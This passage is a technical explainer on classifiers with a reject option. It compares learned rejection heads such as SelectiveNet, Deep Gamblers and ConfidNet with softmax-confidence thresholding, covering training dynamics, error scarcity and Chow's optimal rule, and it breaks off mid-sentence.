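# When a learned rejection head disagrees with the classifier's own confidence

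## Two ways for a classifier to decide when not to answer

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer and leave an input to a person or a slower model. An ordinary classifier names a class for every input, even a blurred photograph or an animal absent from its training data. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, attribute the recent revival of interest to the growing number of applications.

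Their survey distinguishes two reasons for declining to answer. The first is ambiguity, which arises when the classes overlap or the model is too simple for the true boundary between them. More training data fixes neither problem. The second is novelty, which arises when an input looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke or someone designed the input to mislead the classifier.

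A classifier that can decline to answer needs a rule for choosing which inputs to decline. It can use the class probabilities it already computes and decline when none of them is high. Alternatively, its designers can train an extra output, called a rejection head, whose value determines whether the system accepts the prediction. On some inputs, one rule accepts the prediction and the other declines, and we need a few definitions to describe the consequences.

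### Confidence, coverage and risk

A neural-network classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these as class probabilities, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for fox, and 0.10 for dog. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number, and that number, here 0.70, is also used as a measure of confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv named this score softmax response in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), but noted that it had been neural-network folklore for years.

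Turning a confidence score into a decision requires a threshold. The system answers when the score reaches the threshold and declines otherwise, and this yes-or-no rule is called the selection function. Two numbers describe its performance: coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. If the system answers nothing, selective risk is undefined. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) does not record it as zero, which would make a system that never answers look perfect.

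In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), a classifier sorts 811 patients into benign and malignant with 88.4% accuracy, so it makes about 94 mistakes if it answers for everyone. If it answers only for the 731 patients with the highest confidence, it makes 67 mistakes, a selective risk of 9.2%. If it answers only for the top 651, it makes 43, or 6.6%. Declining 80 patients at random would have left about 85 mistakes instead of 67, so the confidence score helps, but only modestly.

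The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under it, AURC, summarizes the curve in one number. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident input, the two most confident, the three most confident and so on, and lower is better. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, so it gets a lower AURC even if its score ranks inputs no better. To correct for this, they subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking would achieve for the same classifier.

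That perfect ranking puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that, for a classifier with accuracy a, this ranking gives a selective risk of zero up to coverage a and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. With this ranking, all 80 patients the ultrasound classifier declined would have been mistakes, leaving only 14 mistakes among the other 731, or 1.9%. It actually made 67, which is much closer to the result of random selection than to 14.

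### Only the order of the scores matters

None of these definitions uses a score's numerical value. A threshold splits the ranked inputs into accepted and rejected, so any two scores that rank the inputs identically give the same possible accepted sets.

This separates selection from calibration. A confidence score is calibrated if predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.99 to one group of inputs, of which it gets 90% right, and 0.95 to another, of which it gets 70% right. Both scores are too high, but a threshold of 0.97 still keeps the better group and drops the worse one. Conversely, a classifier with 88% accuracy that assigns 0.88 to every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for selection. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this point in 2017 to defend softmax response against critics who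 object to reading softmax outputs as probabilities. They replied that, for rejection, the score only has to supply a "coherent *ranking*".

Many popular corrections for overconfident classifiers therefore don't improve selection. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) state in *COVER* that a strictly increasing recalibration preserves the order of the scores and so leaves the attainable accepted sets unchanged. Some corrections, such as histogram binning, make selection worse. Binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, and Rabanser and Papernot warn that selection among the tied inputs then becomes effectively random.

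Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. With two classes this cannot reorder inputs, because softmax response then depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three classes it can. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has logits (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 their softmax responses are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system would accept the first input before the second. At T = 3 the responses are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. A higher temperature gives more weight to the other classes, and the first input has two moderately likely ones, while the second has one strong and one negligible. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare because they need finely tuned logits. In their own experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective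 performance largely unchanged.

Poor calibration alone therefore doesn't make a classifier bad at deciding when to decline. Improving selection requires changing the order in which inputs are ranked, and a separately trained score might help.

### A score with its own parameters

Softmax response adds no parameters, so what the classifier learned about the classes also determines the score. A rejection head has its own weights, trained to separate predictions worth accepting from the rest.

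The best-known design is *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), a network whose shared main body splits into three branches. One branch outputs the class probabilities. Another, the selection head, ends in a single neuron with an output between 0 and 1, and the basic version of the system answers when that output is at least 0.5. The third is used only during training. To get closer to a chosen coverage c, Geifman and El-Yaniv collect the head's outputs on a validation set and set the threshold at their 100(1 − c)th percentile, which is the 20th percentile for 80% coverage. The validation inputs need no labels, because the threshold depends only on the head's outputs.

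Other designs add an abstention logit to the class logits. A classifier for 100 classes then has 101 outputs, with the last one meaning "do not answer", and the softmax runs over all of them. The system declines to answer when the probability of the extra output is too high, so the acceptance score is 1 minus that probability. Deep Gamblers (2019) and Self-Adaptive Training (2020) both work this way but use different training losses.

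There is a reasonable case for adding a learned rejection head. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a rejector that relies on the predictor's confidence is only as good as that confidence, whereas a model that learns to predict and reject together can adapt each part to the other. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise expected a network specialised for one level of coverage to perform better than a threshold applied to a network trained to answer everything.

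Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, take the opposite view. Because the head or the extra logit has its own learned parameters, they argue, it brings another way for the system to fail. The parameters can fit the training data and then fail to generalise, meaning that they give poor results on new inputs, even where the classifier itself generalises well. Feng and colleagues name two symptoms:

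1. The head selects inputs for which the classifier is not confident.
2. The head rejects inputs for which the classifier is confident.

They illustrate both with photographs given to a SelectiveNet that was trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and run at 80% coverage. In one set, the classifier's prediction is wrong and has low confidence, but the head accepts it because the head's output is above the threshold of 0.93. In the other set, the prediction is right and has high confidence, but the head rejects it.

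The photographs are slightly stronger evidence against the head than the definitions are. As worded, both symptoms compare the head with the classifier's confidence, and softmax response passes that comparison by construction because it is the classifier's confidence. The photographs are convincing because they also show which predictions were right. An unconfident prediction that the head accepts may be correct, in which case accepting it was the right decision.

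### Four cells

Comparing the two scores fairly requires keeping the classifier fixed and setting both thresholds to the same coverage. Otherwise the rule that declines more often has an unfair advantage, since any rule can lower its error rate by declining more of the hard cases. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a study of software for public defibrillators, therefore makes each of five abstention rules decline exactly the same number of heart-rhythm segments.

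With the thresholds in place, every input falls into one of four cells:

| | Softmax response accepts | Softmax response rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Head accepts** | both accept | head-only |
| **Head rejects** | softmax-only | both reject |

At equal coverage, the head and softmax response accept the same number of inputs. The "both accept" inputs count toward both totals, so the head-only and softmax-only cells must be the same size. In this case, the two symptoms that Feng and colleagues list occur in equal numbers. For every input the head accepts against the classifier's confidence, it rejects one that softmax response would have accepted.

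Equal coverage says nothing, on the other hand, about how large those cells are. Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, found a stark real case among routing models for radiotherapy. The routers decide which computer-drawn organ outlines may skip human review. Among 2,801 non-empty outlines, one router passed 357 and the other 367, so their coverage was almost identical. Of the 964 outlines that an automatic check had flagged as problematic, the first router passed 3 and the second passed 9, and not one outline was in both groups. (Neither router is a rejection head in the present sense, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

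The cost of disagreement follows from a short calculation. Let c be the common coverage and d the share of all inputs in each disagreement cell, so that both scores accept a share c − d. Write b for the error rate in the "both accept" cell, h for the error rate among head-only inputs and s for the error rate among softmax-only inputs. Then:

- selective risk with the head = [(c − d) × b + d × h] / c
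- selective risk with softmax response = [(c − d) × b + d × s] / c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared term:

**difference in selective risk = (d/c) × (h − s)**

Both lines must use the same classifier. If training the head also changed the classifier's predictions, b would differ between the systems and no longer cancel.

An invented example with 1,000 inputs shows the identity at work:

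| Cell | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Head-only | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Softmax-only | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Both reject | 140 | not needed | not needed |

Each score accepts 800 inputs, so coverage is 80%. With the head, the system makes 20 + 18 = 38 errors, a selective risk of 4.75%. With softmax response, it makes 20 + 6 = 26 errors, or 3.25%. The identity gives the same gap of 1.5 percentage points, because d/c is 0.06/0.80 = 0.075, the error rates differ by 20 points, and 0.075 × 20 = 1.5.

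The factor d/c also limits how much the head can raise selective risk. In the example, the increase could not have exceeded 7.5 points, even if all 60 head-only predictions had been wrong and all 60 softmax-only predictions right. At high coverage the limit is low for any pair of scores, because a disagreement cell cannot contain more inputs than a score rejects. At 95% coverage, d is at most 0.05, so the difference in selective risk is at most about 5.3 points. A head that ranks inputs badly can therefore look harmless if it is evaluated only at high coverage.

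### Disagreement is not yet a failure

The sign of the difference depends only on h − s, which we can't infer from the amount of disagreement. If we swap the two error counts in the example, the head-only inputs contain 6 errors and the softmax-only inputs contain 18. The scores still disagree on the same 120 inputs, and the head still accepts 60 predictions for which the classifier's confidence is low. But the head now has the lower selective risk, 3.25% against 4.75%. To tell the two cases apart, we need the correct answers only for those 120 inputs.

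Disagreement can favour the learned score, as it did in Song and colleagues' work on sleep staging, in which a classifier assigns each 30-second stretch of a brain recording to one of five stages. They kept the classifier's labels fixed and compared softmax response with a learned error score. Each score accepted 20,639 stretches, of which 1,467 were misclassified under softmax response and 867 under the learned score, so selective risk fell from 7.1% to 4.2%. The difference of 600 errors comes entirely from stretches on which the two scores disagreed. The learned score had an advantage, however, because it also used the outputs of a second model that processed the recordings differently.

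A wrong answer can have a high softmax response. Shin and Kim attribute part of the problem to the way softmax response reduces everything in the network's last internal layer to one number. In one image classifier they examined, that layer has 768 dimensions, and a small change in the layer's values along 767 of them leaves softmax response unchanged to a first approximation. Two images can therefore share a confidence of 0.95 even if only one has internal values typical of its predicted class. If a second score detects that difference, its disagreement with softmax response would be justified.

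## How rejection heads are trained and where their errors come from

Training photographs are labeled with their class, but not with whether a system should answer them, so the designer of a rejection head has to build a training signal from something else. Five designs recur in the experiments. Feng and colleagues tested SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trained their classifiers with Deep Gamblers, ConfidNet and a confidence branch from 2018.

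| Design | Acceptance score | When its weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | output of a selection head | jointly with the classifier |
| Deep Gamblers | 1 − probability of the abstention logit | jointly, sometimes after a warm-up without abstention |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 1 − probability of the abstention logit | jointly, after a warm-up |
| ConfidNet | output of a small network that reads the classifier's internal features | afterwards, with the classifier frozen |
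| Confidence branch | output of a second branch beside the class outputs | jointly with the classifier |

In their standard form, all five learn from the same labelled examples as the classifier.

### SelectiveNet

Write ℓᵢ for the classification loss on training example i, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability, and gᵢ for the selection head's output, between 0 and 1. The core of SelectiveNet's training objective is a weighted average of the losses, with the head's outputs as weights:

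**R = Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ**

The network could make R tiny by giving weight to nothing but the easiest example. Geifman and El-Yaniv prevent this with a penalty of λ × max(0, c − ḡ)², where c is the target coverage, ḡ is the average head output and λ is 32. The penalty is one-sided, so coverage above the target costs nothing. (Feng and colleagues print the square inside the maximum, which would penalise excess coverage too.)

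The third branch, the auxiliary head, is trained to classify every example with an ordinary loss that does not depend on the selection head. In the full objective, R plus the penalty has a weight of one half, and the auxiliary loss has the other half. Because the target coverage c appears in the objective, each value of c needs its own network.

### Abstention logits

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. A gambler splits one unit of money among m horses, one for each class, and may keep some back. The network's m + 1 softmax outputs are the split. If the true class received a share p, the reserve is r and a winning bet pays o times the stake, the gambler finishes with o × p + r. Training maximises the logarithm of that sum, which amounts to minimising

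**−log(p + r/o)**

The payoff o has to lie between 1 and m, the number of horses. If o is 1 or less, betting never makes a profit, so the best policy is to abstain on everything. If o is greater than m, betting equally on every horse makes a profit, so the gambler should never keep money in reserve.

Liu and colleagues argue that their own learned rejection score is not the core of their method. For given class probabilities, a formula gives the best reserve without any training. They credit the loss with giving the network a better internal representation of the data. Feng and colleagues later took a similar position against all three of the designs they tested.

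The gambler's loss never tells the abstention output which examples to abstain on. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, supply such a signal from the network's own record. Each training example carries a number t, which starts at 1 and stays there during a warm-up (60 passes through the data by default). After that, every pass replaces t with 0.9t + 0.1p, where p is the probability the network currently gives the labelled class. The loss on the example is

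**−[t × log p + (1 − t) × log r]**

If p stays at 0.3 for ten passes after the warm-up, t falls to 0.54, and 46% of the example's weight trains the network to abstain. But if the network has memorised the example by the end of the warm-up, p is near 1, t hardly moves, and the example contributes almost nothing to training the abstention output.

### ConfidNet and the price of a hint

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) freeze a trained classifier and train a separate network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier scores a photograph of a fox as 0.70 cat, 0.20 fox and 0.10 dog, softmax response is 0.70 but the true-class probability is only 0.20. With K classes, the classifier's prediction is always correct when the true-class probability is above 1/2 and always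 wrong when it is below 1/K, but it can be either in between.

The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate from the image the probability that the classifier gives that class. It passes the classifier's internal features through five layers and learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and the target probability. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues also adjust a copy of the feature layers for ConfidNet, leaving the original unchanged. Training ConfidNet therefore can't make the classifier's predictions worse, a guarantee that none of the joint designs offers.

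When a prediction is correct, the true class and the predicted class are the same, so ConfidNet's target, the true-class probability, equals softmax response. ConfidNet can therefore learn something that softmax response doesn't already contain only from misclassified training examples.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare their method to an exam in which students may buy hints. The network outputs class probabilities and a confidence c. During training, a share 1 − c of the correct answer is mixed into the class probabilities before the loss is computed, and the network pays λ × (−log c) for the help. With p as the probability of the true class, the loss on one example is

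**−log(c × p + 1 − c) − λ × log c**

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c to zero shows that, for a given p, c = λ / [(1 + λ)(1 − p)], capped at 1, minimizes the loss. With λ = 0.1, the best c is 0.11 at p = 0.2, 0.23 at p = 0.6, and 1 for any p above 0.91. Because the best c rises with the true-class probability p, the branch learns much the same thing as ConfidNet, though it has no explicit target.

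### How a low score keeps itself low

In SelectiveNet the head and the classifier shape each other during training, and a short derivation shows how. Differentiating R with respect to the head's output on one example gives

∂R/∂gᵢ = (ℓᵢ × Σg − Σgℓ) / (Σg)²

Since Σgℓ equals R × Σg, this simplifies to

**∂R/∂gᵢ = (ℓᵢ − R) / Σg**

Gradient descent moves each output in the direction that lowers R. It raises the head's output on examples whose loss is below the current weighted average and lowers it on examples above. An invented batch of four examples, with R = 0.49, makes this concrete:

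| Loss | Head output | Derivative of R | Share of the classifier's training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.13 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 27% |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | +0.50 | 13% |

When the average output ḡ is below the target c, the coverage penalty pushes every output up by the same amount, which moves the dividing line from R to R + 2λḡ(c − ḡ). With a target of 80% and an average output of 79%, the line is about 0.5 above R. The penalty changes how many examples the head keeps, but the head still rejects high-loss examples first.

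The last column shows how the head affects the prediction branch. The derivative of R with respect to ℓᵢ is gᵢ/Σg, so the head's output sets how strongly the prediction branch learns from each example. An ordinary average would give the fourth example 25% of the weight. Here it gets 13%, and if the head's output on it drops to 0.04, its share falls to 1.5% and the prediction branch learns almost nothing from it directly. The example's loss then stays high unless learning from similar examples lowers it, and the high loss keeps pushing the head's output down.

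The sigmoid function that keeps the output between 0 and 1 slows recovery further. Its slope at output g is g(1 − g), which is 0.24 at an output of 0.4 but only 0.04 at an output of 0.04. Even if the example later becomes easy, it has little effect on the head's weights.

SelectiveNet is meant to ignore some training examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare it to a student who may skip half the questions in an exam and so studies only half the topics. The network loses little by ignoring a photograph that is unreadable or has the wrong label. But early in training, a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned the example yet. If it starts ignoring the example then, it may never learn it, even if the example isn't hard.

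Geifman and El-Yaniv call the auxiliary head essential because, without it, the network would focus on a fraction c of the examples before it had learned accurate low-level features, and would "overfit to the wrong subset". The auxiliary head trains the shared body of the network on every example, but it doesn't train the prediction branch, which produces the system's answers. It therefore weakens the feedback without removing it. The algebra shows that the feedback exists, but experiments are needed to measure how much it harms a finished network.

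Differentiating the Deep Gamblers loss shows that training raises the abstention logit on an example whenever o × p + r is below 1, where o is the payoff, p is the probability given to the correct class and r is the abstention output. This sum is what a gambler who stakes 1 has left after the bet. At the start of training on ten classes, all eleven outputs are near 1/11, so with a payoff of 2.2 the sum is about 0.29 and training raises the abstention logit on every example.

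As the reserve r grows, the class outputs learn more slowly. When r is 0.9 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over ten classes, the gradient on the true class's logit is about 65 times smaller than in an ordinary ten-class network that also spreads its probability evenly.

Liu and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch with the gambler's loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, abstained on every image when o was below 6.3. Any o below 10 initially pushes the network towards abstention, so between 6.3 and 10 the network evidently learns the classes fast enough to avoid this outcome. To prevent the failure at lower values, they trained with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data before switching to the gambler's loss.

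### SelectiveNet's collapse at low coverage

Feng and colleagues trained SelectiveNet on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at target coverages far below the 70% minimum that Geifman and El-Yaniv had used. Down to 40% coverage it behaved as expected, with a selective risk of 0.58%. At 30% the risk rose to 1.04%, although the network was answering fewer and supposedly easier inputs. The risk was 48.87% at 20% coverage and 99.00% at 10%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. At 10% coverage, Deep Gamblers had a selective risk of 0.80% and Self-Adaptive Training 0.32%.

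The high risk came mainly from the classifier itself, not from the selection head picking the wrong inputs. When Feng and colleagues ranked the same networks' predictions by softmax response instead, the risk was still 47.10% at 20% coverage and 99.00% at 10%. No choice of score could have rescued these networks. If the selection head caused the classifier to fail, it did so during training.

One explanation, which Feng and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that SelectiveNet's objective lets the network set the head's output near zero on the vast majority of training examples with little penalty, especially when the target coverage is as low as 10%. This fits the derivation above, since the penalty vanishes once the average output reaches 0.1. In a batch of 128 images, the prediction branch may then effectively be learning 100 classes from about 13 images.

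This hypothesis does not explain why the networks did no better than chance on the inputs they accepted, since a network that had learned only the easiest tenth of the data should still do well on that tenth. Unstable training could also be the cause. The derivative of R has Σg in its denominator, so for the same gap between ℓᵢ and R, it is eight times as large when the head's average output is 0.1 as when it is 0.8. A bug or an unlucky setting is also possible, since Feng and colleagues used their own implementation of SelectiveNet. Logging the head's outputs during training would help distinguish these explanations.

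Feng and colleagues say that the two abstention-logit methods, unlike SelectiveNet, optimise all examples equally regardless of selection. This is true in that no selection score multiplies the loss, but it overstates how equally the examples contribute to the gradients, as the networks that learned to abstain on everything show.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

Training the head after the classifier avoids the feedback but gives the head few errors to learn from, because a modern network rarely misclassifies data it has already fitted.

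Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, measured how badly this can go on the full ImageNet collection, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They took two published classifiers, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a ResNet, and froze them. They then trained a confidence network on the same training images to predict whether the classifier was right, and tested it on 50,000 new images. The results below are for a ViT confidence network judging the ViT classifier, which gets 83.9% of the new images right:

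| Loss used to train the confidence network | Correct predictions accepted | Errors caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on right or wrong | 99.99% | 0.02% | 51.6% |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard cases) | 99.15% | 1.35% | 52.4% |
| Squared error on true-class probability | 99.73% | 0.00% | 60.1% |
| Steep slope loss | 87.52% | 38.27% | 73.7% |

The classifier makes about 8,050 errors on these images, and the network trained with cross-entropy flagged about two of them. Luo and colleagues state that networks trained with the three older losses catch fewer than 1% of errors "in all cases", but in their own results a ViT confidence network trained with focal loss caught 7.7% of the ResNet's errors.

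The low figures in the "errors caught" column depend on a fixed threshold, which a rejection system can change. The squared-error row is especially misleading because, with 1,000 classes, a prediction counted as caught only if its score fell to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, the same method also caught 0.00% of errors, yet it ranked predictions slightly better than softmax response did.

AUC doesn't have this defect. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error, so chance is 50% whatever the threshold. With cross-entropy, AUC was between 51% and 54% for all four pairings of confidence network and classifier, which makes such a head nearly useless for rejection at any coverage.

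Luo and colleagues give two reasons for the poor AUC: correct predictions dominate the training data, and on complex images errors are hard to tell from correct predictions. The first reason is an inference, though results with their fourth loss, the steep slope loss, give it some support. This loss caps the penalty at about 2.4 for distrusting a correct prediction and about 20 for trusting an error. With it, the same architecture trained on the same images reached an AUC of 73.7%, so the training set contained usable information about errors that training with the usual losses had not extracted. The steep slope loss also differs from the others in shape, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra weight on errors caused the improvement.

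The head's performance is probably not limited by its size. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports that making the head deeper leaves its performance unchanged.

DeVries and Taylor also ran short of misclassified training examples. As training went on, their confidence output often drifted to 1 for every example. To prevent this, they set a budget for the average hint penalty and lowered the penalty's weight λ whenever the average fell below the budget. This kept the output from saturating, but once a large network classified every training example correctly, it began to assign low confidence to examples that should have been easy.

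The formula for the c that minimizes the loss suggests why. If every p is close to 1, the network uses no hints, so λ keeps falling until hints lower the total loss even on easy examples. At λ = 0.01, a hint lowers the total loss on any example with p below 0.99. DeVries and Taylor describe the degradation but don't give this derivation. They addressed the problem by cropping, flipping and partly masking the training images so that some stayed difficult.

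### What held-out data changes

An alternative is to train the head on labelled examples the classifier has never seen. The classifier's errors on those examples are the kind it will make in use, whereas its errors on the training set come from examples it failed to memorise.

Corbière and colleagues tested training ConfidNet on held-out data by setting aside 10% of the training data for it. They scored each version by the area under its precision-recall curve for detecting errors, where higher is better. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using held-out data lowered the score from 57.3% to 33.4% with one classifier and from 43.9% to 34.2% with another. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 49.9% to 48.9%. It rose only on CIFAR-100, from 73.68% to 73.85%, a gain too small to mean much.

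This pattern makes sense given the number of errors in each set. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out digits, so 6,000 held-out digits contain fewer than 180 errors, while the other 54,000 contain more. On CIFAR-100, the classifier got 95.6% of its training images right but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. The 5,000 held-out images therefore contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 in the 45,000 training images. Held-out errors are better examples for training the rejection head, but there are usually fewer of them, and holding out data leaves less for training the classifier. Corbière and colleagues expect holding out data to help mainly when the classifier's accuracy is low or moderate.

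The threshold also depends on the data used to set it. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax-response threshold to accept 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it accepted only 60.2% of the test images because the classifier was more confident on images it had trained on. Softmax response is therefore affected by the difference between fitted and new data, although a shift in the overall level of the scores does less harm than a bad ranking.

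Some recent work creates the missing errors artificially. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains networks that recognise actions from several inputs, such as video and optical flow (a record of how the pixels move). The method swaps some of the two inputs' internal features to produce contradictory examples, and labels these partly with the true class and partly with an extra "outlier" class. Training on these artificial failures improves the classifier's own confidence. At test time, the method drops the extra class and ranks predictions by softmax response, without using a separate score to decide what to accept.

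### Heads that tie on held-out data

A rejection head that performs well on held-out data may be only one of several that would have done equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Incidental details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which predictor it returns. They trained sets of models that matched on held-out data and stress-tested them, for example on corrupted images or data from a different source. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, models that differed only in incidental details could behave very differently on these tests.

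Rejection heads seem especially exposed to this. Suppose two heads for the same classifier each accept 800 of 1,000 inputs and agree on 740 of them. Each also accepts 60 inputs that the other rejects, and each set of 60 contains 12 errors. The heads then have the same selective risk, so a held-out test can't separate them. If the data changes so that the first head's 60 inputs still contain 12 errors but the second head's contain 30, the second head's selective risk becomes 2.25 percentage points higher than the first's. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the original test. When only a few thousand errors, or a few hundred, determine what a head learns, many such heads are possible.

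D'Amour and colleagues studied ordinary predictors, so this extension to heads is plausible but has not been measured. Their results also count against softmax response, because two classifiers that perform equally well on held-out data can assign different confidences under distribution shift. However, fixing the classifier also fixes softmax response, while training can still produce many different heads on top of that classifier.

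Poor performance under shift isn't enough by itself to show underspecification. Luo and colleagues tested their ViT confidence networks on blurred images, where the classifier's accuracy fell to 31.8%. AUC dropped from 60.1% to 54.3% for the squared-error loss and from 73.7% to 64.3% for the steep slope loss. Every head trained this way could have this defect. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in the training data, so every accurate model trained on that data would have the same fault.

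To distinguish the two causes, one could freeze a classifier, train the same head from several random starting points, and compare the heads on shifted data. If they all get worse by the same amount, the training data is causing the errors. If they perform equally well on held-out data but differently on shifted data, the head is underspecified.

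## What theory says about a separate rejector

Even if all the training problems of rejection heads were solved, a separate head would not be worth having for a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities. The proof takes only a few lines. Real classifiers only estimate those probabilities, and the rest of the theory concerns what a head can do about errors in the estimates.

### Chow's rule

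Chow assigned a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and ε, a number below 1/2, to declining. Suppose we know the true probability of every class for a given input, and call the largest one m. Answering with the most probable class has an expected loss of 1 − m, and no other answer has a lower one. The system should therefore answer when 1 − m is below ε. If ε is 0.2, it answers whenever the most probable class has a probability above 0.8.

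Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the same kind of rule is optimal whether the designer sets a penalty for declining, a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk, with only the threshold changing. It therefore makes little difference that a risk-coverage curve fixes the coverage instead of a penalty.

The proof for fixed coverage swaps accepted inputs with rejected ones. Suppose a system accepts an input with m = 0.6 and rejects one with m = 0.9. Swapping them keeps coverage the same and lowers the chance of an error on the accepted input from 0.4 to 0.1. Such a swap lowers the risk whenever an accepted input has a smaller m than a rejected one, so no swap can lower it further once the system accepts exactly the inputs with the largest m.

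To see that no other accepted set does better, let A contain the inputs with the largest m, down to a threshold t, and let B be any other set of the same size. Inputs in both sets contribute the same expected errors to each. The inputs found only in A all have m of at least t, and the equally many inputs found only in B all have m of at most t. B therefore can't have fewer expected errors than A. (If several inputs tie at exactly t, the system can accept some of them at random to reach the desired coverage.)

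If the classifier outputs the true class probabilities, its softmax response equals m. A rejection head that reads the same input can at best rank inputs as well as m does. To do better, it would need information that the input doesn't contain, such as a second measurement.

### What a score has to rank

A trained classifier's probabilities are estimates, and its answer may not be the most probable class. Franc and colleagues' result for fixed coverage still holds for any fixed classifier, however bad, if we replace m with q, the probability that this classifier's answer is right. The same exchange argument proves it.

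They call a score a proper uncertainty score if it is lower for one input than for another whenever the classifier's expected loss is lower for the first. When all errors have the same loss, this means ranking inputs by q. Softmax response is the special case that uses the classifier's estimated probabilities in the formula for q.

Softmax response ranks inputs perfectly if it equals q for every input. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) distinguishes this pointwise calibration from ordinary calibration, which only concerns averages and so doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

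In principle, a head can learn q directly. Franc and colleagues freeze the classifier and train a score to predict its loss by minimising the squared error. They prove that the best possible score under this objective is the expected loss itself. Their second method penalises each error by the share of inputs that the score ranks as equally or more uncertain, so a confident error costs the most. The best score under this objective also ranks inputs correctly. (Franc and colleagues also state that AURC is never more than twice this penalty. That fails for four inputs if the only error has the highest confidence, since AURC is then 0.52 and the penalty 0.25. The ranking result doesn't depend on it.)

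Both guarantees assume that the score can be any function and that training minimises the average loss over the whole data distribution. A head trained on a few hundred errors is far from meeting these conditions.

### When the classifier is too simple

In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue for a separate rejector because thresholding the predictor's confidence can be too restrictive when the predictor comes from a limited family of functions. They choose the predictor from one family and the rejector from another, and train the two together.

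Their example has two classes and inputs on a line, with a predictor that can only place a single boundary. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Spread 1,000 inputs evenly between 0 and 10:

- Between 0 and 4, the class is a coin toss.
- Between 4 and 7, every input is negative.
- Between 7 and 10, every input is positive.

With the best boundary, at 7, the predictor makes about 200 errors, all on inputs below 4. A linear predictor's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it is highest near 0, where the predictor does no better than chance. At 60% coverage, thresholding this confidence rejects the inputs between 5 and 9, all of which the predictor classifies correctly. The 600 accepted inputs include all 200 errors, so the selective risk is 33%, compared with 20% at full coverage. A separate rejector that accepts inputs above 4 makes no errors at the same 60% coverage.

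Moving the boundary doesn't help. With the boundary at 2, the confidence rule could reject exactly the inputs below 4, but the predictor would classify everything above 4 as positive and misclassify 300 of the 600.

The rejector in this example is as simple as the predictor, since each needs one cut-off. The separate rejector helps because its cut-off can be in a different place from the predictor's. A more flexible classifier would learn a probability of 0.5 below 4, making the separate rejector unnecessary. It's therefore unclear how well the example applies to deep networks. Their last layer is linear, so the same problem could arise there, but training also shapes the features that this layer takes as input.

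Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a trained pair can do on new data. For n training examples and families whose outputs are +1 or −1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

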